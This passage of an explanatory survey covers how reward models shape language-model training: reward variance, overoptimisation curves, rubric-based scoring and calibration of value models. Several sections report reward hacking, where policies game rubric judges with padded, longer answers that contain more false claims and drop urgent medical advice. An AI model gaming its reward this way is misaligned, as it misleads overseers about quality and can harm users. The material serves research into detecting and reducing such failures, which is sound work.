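A weak gradient at the start doesn't by itself prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that it can't when variance is low, because the higher derivatives, which govern how fast the gradient changes, also become small. They conclude that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

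constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer, since the cube root of 1,000 is 10. The result holds for both the gold and proxy rewards, and it covers language models that write one token at a time. The constant depends on the size of the desired gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the model's structure.

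This is only a lower bound, so training may take much longer, even when the variance is high. Multiplying all the scores by a constant isn't a reliable remedy, because it also magnifies the noise in the estimated gradient. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that this scaling did not change their results.

### Why an accurate scorer can be a poor teacher

The squeezing scorer in the burn example is perfectly accurate but has almost no variance, so a model trained with it would learn slowly. Suppose another scorer gives 1 to the best answer, A, but ranks the rest in reverse order, with 0 for B, 0.1 for C, 0.2 for D and 0.3 for the harmful answer E. It ranks only four of the ten pairs correctly, but its variance is about 0.13.

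If the policy gives all five answers equally often, the average score from this second scorer is 0.32. Only A scores above that, so training makes A more likely and at first makes every other answer less likely. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified type of policy. For any starting policy, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate scorer and much faster with an almost completely inaccurate one.

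But training with the inaccurate scorer works well only because the policy sometimes gives answer A. If the policy never gave A, it would learn to give the harmful answer E, which has the highest score of the remaining four.

The best scorer for training depends on the policy being trained. Razin and colleagues prove this with two scorers that each give a high score to a different good response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that often gives one of these responses but almost never the other learns quickly from the scorer that favors the common response and arbitrarily slowly from the scorer that favors the rare one.

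They also tested this with four public reward models and several language models. No single reward model produced the largest gain in gold reward for every policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in gold reward.

### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the effect of variance more directly with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. Human judgements are expensive, so they used ArmoRM's scores as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose answers came from the policy itself rather than from UltraFeedback, a standard collection of responses by other models.

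The researchers created a sixth scorer by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order, which made it perfectly accurate by definition. They also put all the scorers on a common scale so that differences in variance would not just reflect different units.

| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
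| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy against each scorer with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. The perfectly accurate scorer with small gaps between its scores raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than less accurate scorers did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

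After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in gold reward. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain in gold reward, at 0.94.

These correlations come from only six scorers, one of which the researchers designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. That scorer helps make accuracy look useless or even harmful, and the researchers say the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models. The gold reward was also a model's score, so the experiment doesn't show directly that people would have preferred the resulting answers.

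The theory assumes that training can calculate the exact gradient, whereas in practice algorithms estimate it from samples. The results on accurate scorers that make training slow and on different policies also assume a "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible response. In a real language model, making one response more likely also changes the probability of similar responses.

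The results might also differ for GRPO because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. If a scorer shrinks every gap within a group by the same factor, this division restores the original advantages, apart from rounding and noise. The bound on training time is therefore more relevant to methods such as RLOO. With GRPO, the greater danger is that noise determines the order of nearly equal scores.

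The advantage of high variance may also be temporary. When training on a learned reward model continued for long enough, the gold reward levelled off sooner than in training on the gold reward itself, and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Policies trained with more accurate scorers also typically reached a given level of gold reward while staying closer to their starting point. Best-of-N sampling generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters here, so a perfectly accurate scorer is always optimal.

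### When high variance is not enough

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the theory to methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), by Shang, Strauss and colleagues from the same research group, complicates the theory by showing that a scorer with high variance can improve the policy quickly at first but then leave it stuck on mediocre answers.

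In their simplified setting, the push towards an answer is its probability times its advantage. Suppose the best answer scores 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer scores 0.8 and has a probability of 30%, and all other answers score −1. The average score is −0.44, so the best answer has an advantage of 1.44 and the mediocre one has an advantage of 1.24. But the push towards the mediocre answer is about 26 times stronger because the policy gives it 30 times as often. As the mediocre answer becomes more likely, the average score approaches 0.8, and the best answer's advantage falls towards 0.2.

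Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. They also show that a scorer can avoid the delay by wrongly giving the mediocre answer the lowest possible score, which in the example would reduce the initial reward variance from 0.70 to 0.04. So when the best answer is rare enough, training can reach it sooner with the scorer that has far lower initial variance. This doesn't contradict Razin and colleagues, whose bound concerns the time needed for a given gain. The high-variance scorer can produce a large early gain by moving the policy from bad answers to mediocre ones.

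The same problem can occur in language models. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that followed both sometimes worked better. In other cases, the model learned both instructions with partial credit and failed without it.

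They also trained four language models against 13 reward models and checked whether accuracy predicted the gain in gold reward. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for versions of accuracy that ignored errors unlikely to affect training. This supports the claim that accuracy alone is a poor guide, and it covers a wider range of reward models than the Pythia experiment did. However, the gold reward again came from a model.

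High reward variance can also come from chance. Wang and colleagues made the slippery-grid task increasingly random, so that the same choices led to different outcomes. Concentrating training on prompts with high reward variance helped when randomness was at or below 50%, but the benefit disappeared at 80% to 100%, where much of the variation in reward came from luck.

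## How can optimising a high score make outcomes worse?

Training against a learned score usually improves a model's answers at first, but if it goes on long enough, the answers can get worse while the score keeps rising. This is called overoptimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Tied scores can waste a training run, but overoptimisation can make the model worse than it was before training, even as the training log shows steady progress.

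### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Developers had often seen overoptimisation, but measuring it carefully would have taken a very large number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as true quality by definition. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher score as better. The researchers used 90% of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

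They optimised in two ways: with best-of-n sampling, which selects among n answers and leaves the policy alone, and with reinforcement learning (PPO), which changes the policy itself. For both, they plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Best-of-n has a KL divergence too, because keeping only the winner makes some answers more likely than they were. It depends only on n:

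KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The best of 1,000 answers has a KL divergence of about 6, and the best of 60,000 about 10. Two simple curves fitted the gold rewards well:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constants a and b differ between the two methods. With a larger b, the proxy's errors lower the gold reward sooner.

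The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where its slope is zero, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n would do best at a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 answers, and would lose all its gain at a KL divergence of 16, which takes about 24 million. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gently, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the peak KL divergence.

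The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The other curve is less reliable because it can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimisation could go further before it did harm. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. A KL penalty made training stop closer to the starting policy, but it did not change the gold reward at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues compare the penalty's effect to early stopping, and warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

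This design leaves out labelling errors, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Human raters sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and optimisation can exploit that too.

### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the gold reward depends on the number of comparisons behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers are relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true quality is at most

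σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The first limit, K, comes from how far the policy can move, and the second comes from how much can be learned from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and we can only expect an answer that appears in no comparison to be of average quality. So a policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM draws, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. If p is 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by about a tenth.

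As a rule of thumb, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies increasing it by about 2.3. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

The researchers tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each. For the smallest proxy, the predicted √(log M) curve explained 99.2% of the variation and a log M curve explained 99.0%, which is no real difference. With noisy labels, the log M curve fitted that proxy very slightly better. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, the √(log M) curve fitted significantly better. Growth proportional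 to M or √M fitted badly throughout.

The experiment is narrower than the title suggests. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training one, and a model again supplied the preferences. They also increased the amount of data by adding new prompts, so the result is little evidence about the effect of collecting more comparisons on the same prompts.

Their formula also explains a plateau but not a fall, because the bound stays flat once K exceeds the second limit. In their proof, the proxy gives every answer its expected quality given the comparisons, so unfamiliar answers get an average score. The average proxy reward of any policy then equals its average gold reward, so raising one can't lower the other. Real reward models extrapolate, and may give an unfamiliar answer a very high score. The gold reward can fall only if the proxy scores such answers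 wrongly, which takes more than a lack of information about them.

### Which errors does optimisation exploit?

Random error is the simplest candidate. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true quality of an answer with score s is then

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of each extra point of score is real improvement. The score overstates the improvement, but the gold reward still rises with it. Much the same is true when the noise is small and bounded. The gold reward fell in the experiments, so some other kind of error must have caused the drop.

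The researchers mainly suspect that the policy produced answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may learn that longer is better at any length. Training the policy against that proxy then lengthens its answers well past the point where length helps. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

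Noise with extreme values is another possibility. An error is heavy-tailed if very large values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an error above t is 1/t², and that errors have nothing to do with quality. Now take a policy that behaves normally 99.9% of the time, and otherwise gives one of the answers whose score is more than a million points too high. Those answers originally had a probability of one in a trillion, so the KL divergence is roughly

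0.001 × log(0.001 / 0.000000000001) ≈ 0.02

The KL divergence is tiny, yet the average proxy reward has risen by about 1,000 points or more, and the answers are no better than before. Choosing answers with even larger reward errors, but less often, can make the proxy gain as large as one likes while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. A KL penalty therefore offers no protection here. If the errors were normally distributed instead, a KL divergence of 0.02 could raise the average error by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

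In this example the gold reward stays flat. It would fall if the answers with enormous scoring errors were also worse than average, as garbled or evasive text might be. A scale with a maximum rules out errors of this size, which is one argument for bounded rewards, but it can also give very different answers the same top score.

### Why the top of the scale matters most

Training with a KL penalty maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. For a starting policy π₀ and a score r, the policy that does this best has an exact form:

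π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, call it π* and substitute it into the objective, which then becomes

β × log Z − β × (KL divergence of the policy from π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero for π* itself and negative for all others.

The formula multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential function of its score. With β = 0.1, if one answer scores half a point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's increases by a factor of 148. Two answers with the same score keep their original probability ratio, however weak the penalty is.

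In an invented example of optimising towards a score ceiling, 20% of the starting policy's answers to a prompt get the maximum score of 1, and the other 80% get 0.5. One in every hundred answers is harmful but still gets the maximum score, and no other answers are harmful.

| KL penalty | Answers with the top score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% |
| β = 0.5 | 40% | 2% |
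| β = 0.1 | 97% | 4.9% |
| β close to 0 | 100% | 5% |

Strong optimisation makes harmful answers five times as common, because the policy converges on the answers that share the top score, and 5% of those are harmful. Best-of-n has the same effect if it breaks ties at random. With 16 answers to choose from, it already picks a harmful one 4.9% of the time.

The result depends on how many of the lower-scoring answers are harmful. If a tenth of them were, the overall harmful share would fall from 9% to 5%. Training would then have made the model safer overall, even though the kind of harm the scorer misses would have become five times as common. In either case, the average reward would rise to a perfect 1, and the score would not show the remaining harm.

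*Chasing the Tail* uses the same formula to prove that a scorer's mistakes do most damage among the answers it scores highest. It assumes that true quality and proxy scores are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the starting policy's answers. If g(u) is the true quality of the answer with proxy score u, the optimised policy's average quality is the average of g(u) weighted by exp(u/β). The KL divergence depends only on β, so scorers with different mistakes can be compared directly. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of the scores has 63% of the weight and the bottom tenth has less than 0.01%.

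The theorem also shows how much a given ranking mistake lowers the win rate. If a scorer ranks everything correctly except that it reverses the order of the best tenth, the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy rises to between 92% and 93% as β shrinks, then slips back to 90%, because the highest-scoring answer is really only at the 90th percentile. Reversing the best half would bring the final win rate down to 50%, no better than before training. Conversely, ranking only the best 10% correctly is nearly enough at a moderate KL divergence.

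The theorem uses evenly spread scores, so it excludes ties at a ceiling, but the exponential formula covers them. If a scorer gives the best fifth of answers the same top score, strong optimisation ends with a random choice among them and a win rate of 90%. Ranking that fifth in reverse order would give 80%. A tie among good answers therefore does less harm than a wrong ranking. In the illustration, the danger came from a bad answer that shared the top score.

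### Refining a rubric by comparing great answers

Rubrics often give two strong answers the same score, and *Chasing the Tail* also proposes a remedy for this. A language model first writes a rubric for each prompt. The procedure then scores a pool of answers from other, stronger models and asks the language model what distinguishes the top two. It turns the difference into a new or sharper criterion and repeats with the revised rubric. For one medical question about serious symptoms, two great answers tied until the procedure added a criterion for saying that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

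The researchers tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO. They varied the answers used to develop the rubrics: a pair from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), pairs from a great one (Gemini 2.5 Pro), or pairs from a varied pool of 16 answers by several excellent models. The win rates below are against Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size.

| Rubric | Health: win rate | Health: HealthBench score | Finance: win rate |
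|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| Refined with 1 good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| Refined with 1 great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Refined with 4 great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
| Refined with 4 great and varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

One great pair helped more than one good pair, which fits the theorem. Four pairs helped further, but they also gave the rubric more rounds of refinement, so better coverage of the top may not explain all of the gain. Variety added 3 points in health and less than 1 in finance. In longer training runs, win rates under the initial rubrics peaked early and then dropped quickly, while the rubrics with four varied pairs delayed the decline until late in training.

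GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates. *Chasing the Tail* deliberately uses one model for both so that differences between two judges' preferences don't affect the experiment, but the policy may partly have learned GPT-4.1's preferences. Scores also rose on HealthBench, a more independent check because physicians wrote the rubrics for this medical test.

The refined rubrics were still poor at comparing strong answers. Refining the rubrics with four varied pairs raised their agreement with GPT-4.1's preference from 40.3% to 47.9% on pairs of strong answers, with ties counted as errors, and from 66.2% to 69.8% on pairs of weaker answers.

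### What rubrics reward

Rubric-based scoring can fail because the judge credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate these failures by having three leading models from different companies check the training judge's work. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).

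At regular intervals, three checking models assessed the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely touched on the right topic, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

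A better judge does not fix a flawed rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three checking models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by about 1 point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

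The make-up of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria about correctness or what to avoid. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated.

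The answers also became longer and contained more false claims. The researchers call the evidence correlational because they did not train a policy on a rubric with a different balance and compare the results.

### When one criterion can pay for another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same reversal and attributes much of it to how the criteria are combined into a single number, usually by a weighted sum. Suppose a rubric for the burn question has ten criteria of equal weight, and one of them asks for the step that prevents further injury. An answer without that step loses 0.1 but can make up the loss by satisfying any easier criterion, so the score gives the policy no incentive to prefer the harder one.

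Training a 4-billion-parameter model on a weighted sum of medical rubric scores raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

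The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets all the criteria in that group. Each group has a failure clause, such as one about delaying urgent care, which cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. In the burn example, if the crucial step belonged to a group of five criteria and the answer met the other four, omitting that step would lower the score by 0.5 instead of 0.1.

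| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and different weights made almost no difference, whereas grouping the unchanged criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. This is good evidence that the weighted sum causes part of the loss. But asking the judge for one overall score on the whole list worked equally well, so the result doesn't show that the strict all-or-nothing rule is responsible for the improvement.

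ProRubric's model still scores far lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. The researchers point out that the group scores are still added together, so extra material can still raise the total. They also describe the untrained model as cautious, with answers that fail most of the detailed requirements. The remaining loss is also consistent with Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics omit important faults. A language model assigned all the scores in the table, even those on the physicians' criteria.

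Merging everything into a single group gave the same appropriateness as ProRubric but lower coverage. In about two thirds of the groups of sampled answers, every answer then received the same reward, so those groups gave GRPO no training signal. A stricter rule can prevent one way of gaming the reward but also create more ties.

The collapse also depends on the subject. Under a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but rose by 16 in creative and other writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not establish why.

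### Hiding part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the criteria and the weighted sum but remove a random part of the rubric at every training step. They reason that a fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut every time. If a policy learns that a bulleted summary satisfies "well organised", adding one raises its score on every prompt that has the criterion. With dropout, it raises the score only some of the time. Each step uses the same reduced rubric for all answers to one prompt, so their scores remain comparable.

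The researchers trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on other questions and had both the training judge and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell as the answers got worse, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On the training questions, the reward had saturated, averaging 98% over steps 400 to 600.

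| Model and subject | Peak gold score, no dropout | Late gold score, no dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

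Dropout raised the late scores (averaged over steps 400 to 600) by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, but hardly changed the reward on the training questions. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Most settings were run only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because one copy often remains when another is removed. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes them all half the time, and it gave better gold scores than ordinary dropout at every model size.

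Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, an existing method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. It produced the lowest late gold score of any medical run at that size, 27.0%, even though the weighting should strengthen the training signal. The criteria that best separate the answers may be the ones the policy is learning to game.

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In every row of the table, the peak without dropout is higher than the late score with it, so a developer who could detect the peak would do better to stop there. But the training reward doesn't show when the score has peaked, and the stronger judge costs about 20 times as much to run.

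Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, sample its answers, and then calculate how probable the same answers would be if the policy had not seen the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it, the probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together. In their four main runs, this measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the checking models' scores, and it reached its best value within 100 training steps of theirs. But it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out.

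## Can a value score be calibrated and still tell us nothing?

A value model that predicts 0.9 for every unfinished answer is perfectly calibrated if 90% of the answers turn out to be correct, but its scores are useless for deciding which answers to keep. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and it is a poor test of whether a model is saturated. A badly calibrated model may still rank outcomes well.

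### Calibrated about what?

A value model predicts a partial solution's success probability, which *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines as the chance that a given language model will reach the correct final answer from there. This probability depends on which language model finishes the solution. A value model is calibrated if 70% of the partial solutions it scores at 0.7 lead to a correct final answer, and likewise for every other score.

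The gap between two scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model implies a probability that people will prefer one answer to the other, not a probability of success. *RewardUQ* (2026) defines these probabilities as calibrated when they match how often people prefer the answer. For example, people should prefer answers given a probability of 0.7 70% of the time.

A reward model's predictions of which answer people prefer can be calibrated without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. A model that gives every answer the same score predicts a 0.5 probability that people prefer the first answer in any pair. If the answers in each pair come in random order, people prefer the first one half the time, so the predictions are perfectly calibrated.

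*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports on the calibration of its reward models, which it calls preference models. Models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. The researchers trusted the models' probabilities only for answers like those in the training data. They found significant failures when training pushed the policy towards much higher scores, and recommended updating the preference models with new data as the policy improved.

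### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram sorts predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots the success rate in each bin against the average prediction. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

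ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin) × |average prediction − success rate|

Park and colleagues warn that a collapsed predictor can score well on expected calibration error (ECE). If a model returns the average success rate for every input, all its predictions fall in one bin and the ECE is zero.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. It can be split into parts that show what the ECE misses. Group together all attempts that received the same prediction f, and let o be the success rate in that group. The average squared error in the group is

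(f − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term comes from predicting the wrong level, and the second from outcomes varying within the group. If w is the group's share of all attempts and ō is the overall success rate, then the total variance of the outcomes, ō(1 − ō), is the average variance within groups plus Σ w(o − ō)², the variance between them. Substituting this into the average over all groups gives

Brier score = Σ w(f − o)² − Σ w(o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

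The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much success rates differ between attempts with different predictions, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate. For the model that always predicts 0.9, the Brier score is 0 − 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

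For comparison, suppose that two thirds of the attempts are easy and always succeed, and the rest are hard and succeed 70% of the time. The overall success rate is again 90%. A second model predicts 0.999 for the easy attempts and 0.99 for the hard ones, so it ranks them correctly but greatly overstates how often the hard ones succeed.

| Predictions | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | ECE, ten bins | Chance that a success outranks a failure |
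|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.97 for all | 0.005 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 50% |
| 0.999 for easy, 0.99 for hard | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 87% |
| 1 for easy, 0.7 for hard | 0 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0 | 87% |

The last column counts ties as half. The model that separates easy attempts from hard ones has the worst Brier score and the worst ECE in the table, so anyone choosing by either measure would choose a constant score instead. A reliability diagram with ten bins would not help, because it puts 0.99 and 0.999 in the top bin and plots them as a single point.

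### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration passes every score through a function fitted to observed outcomes. Isotonic regression fits a function that never decreases, usually a step function. In the example, it would turn 0.99 into 0.7 and 0.999 into 1, lowering the Brier score from 0.098 to 0.070.

Temperature scaling is less flexible. It converts a score to log-odds, divides by a constant T and turns the result back into a probability. With T = 5.4, the 0.99 becomes 0.70 as desired, but the 0.999 becomes 0.78, even though attempts with that score always succeed. Scores above 0.5 also stay above 0.5 whatever T is, so temperature scaling alone can't correct a model that predicts 0.9 where the success rate is 10%.

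Neither method can separate tied scores, because a function gives the same output for the same input. Recalibrating the model that predicts 0.97 for everything produces one that predicts 0.9 for everything, which is the correct level but still has zero resolution. Isotonic regression can also create new ties, because it fits a step function and gives every score on the same step the same value.

A calibrated reward can still leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that judge models' raw output probabilities are overconfident, and uses a calibrated probability as the reward. If the calibrated judge gave 0.9 to every answer in a group, GRPO would get no training signal from that group, even if 0.9 was exactly right on average.

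A low expected calibration error (ECE) is more informative when reported with a measure of ranking. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), training cut a reward model's ECE on RewardBench from 26.7% to 5.2%. Its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 90.9%, which rules out a collapse to a constant score. *WildReward* (2026) uses half of a test set to fit a curve that turns score gaps into probabilities, and reports an ECE of 2.76% on the other half. That figure alone doesn't show how often the model orders answers correctly.

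### Overconfident process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and researchers often read its score as a probability of success. Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the strongest small open models of this kind, on solutions by six language models. They estimated the true success probabilities by having each language model finish its partial solutions many times and counting the correct answers.

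The expected calibration error was between 0.10 and 0.28 on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, and between 0.24 and 0.51 on harder problems from the AIME competition. Depending on the language model, predictions that were too high accounted for 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH500, and for at least 96% on AIME.

This overconfidence doesn't matter for best-of-n sampling, which needs only the order of the scores. It does matter for deciding how many answers to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer is

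log(0.01) / log(1 − p), rounded up

The formula gives 2 attempts for p = 0.9 and 21 for p = 0.2. Park and colleagues used the process reward model's score for each question as p and allowed up to 64 attempts. With the uncorrected scores, the formula gave an average of only 1.04 attempts on MATH500. It gives a single attempt only when p is at least 0.99, so at least 96% of the questions must have scored that high. The six language models solved between 23% and 80% of the questions on a single attempt.

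On AIME, the average was 1.25 attempts, which means that at least three quarters of the questions scored 0.99 or more. The language models solved between 0.4% and 14% of the questions, so this is a clear case of a saturated value model. The average was the same for all six language models because the process reward model was given only the question, not which model would answer it.

Park and colleagues corrected the scores by replacing the model's final layer and training the new one on about 500 questions with estimated success rates. The new layer predicts several quantiles of the success probability, and they used the 10th percentile to set the number of attempts. With the corrected scores, the weakest language model solved 46.2% of MATH500 using 64% of the full budget of 64 attempts per question. It solved 22.8% with the uncorrected scores and 47.6% with the full budget. On AIME, using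 the corrected scores took more than 90% of the budget, so it saved little.

The new layer takes as input the model's hidden state, which is its internal representation of the problem and the solution so far. It can therefore give different scores to two partial solutions that originally had the same one. Ordinary recalibration methods such as temperature scaling and isotonic regression use only the original score, so they can't make this distinction. They worked well for weak language models, where the scores consistently overstated the chance of success, but typically failed on AIME.

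The corrected model's best result shows the weakness of ECE. Its ECE fell to 0.004 for the language model that solves 0.4% of AIME problems, but always predicting failure would have given about the same figure. The error is 0.13 under a variant of ECE that weights every bin equally, however few predictions it contains.

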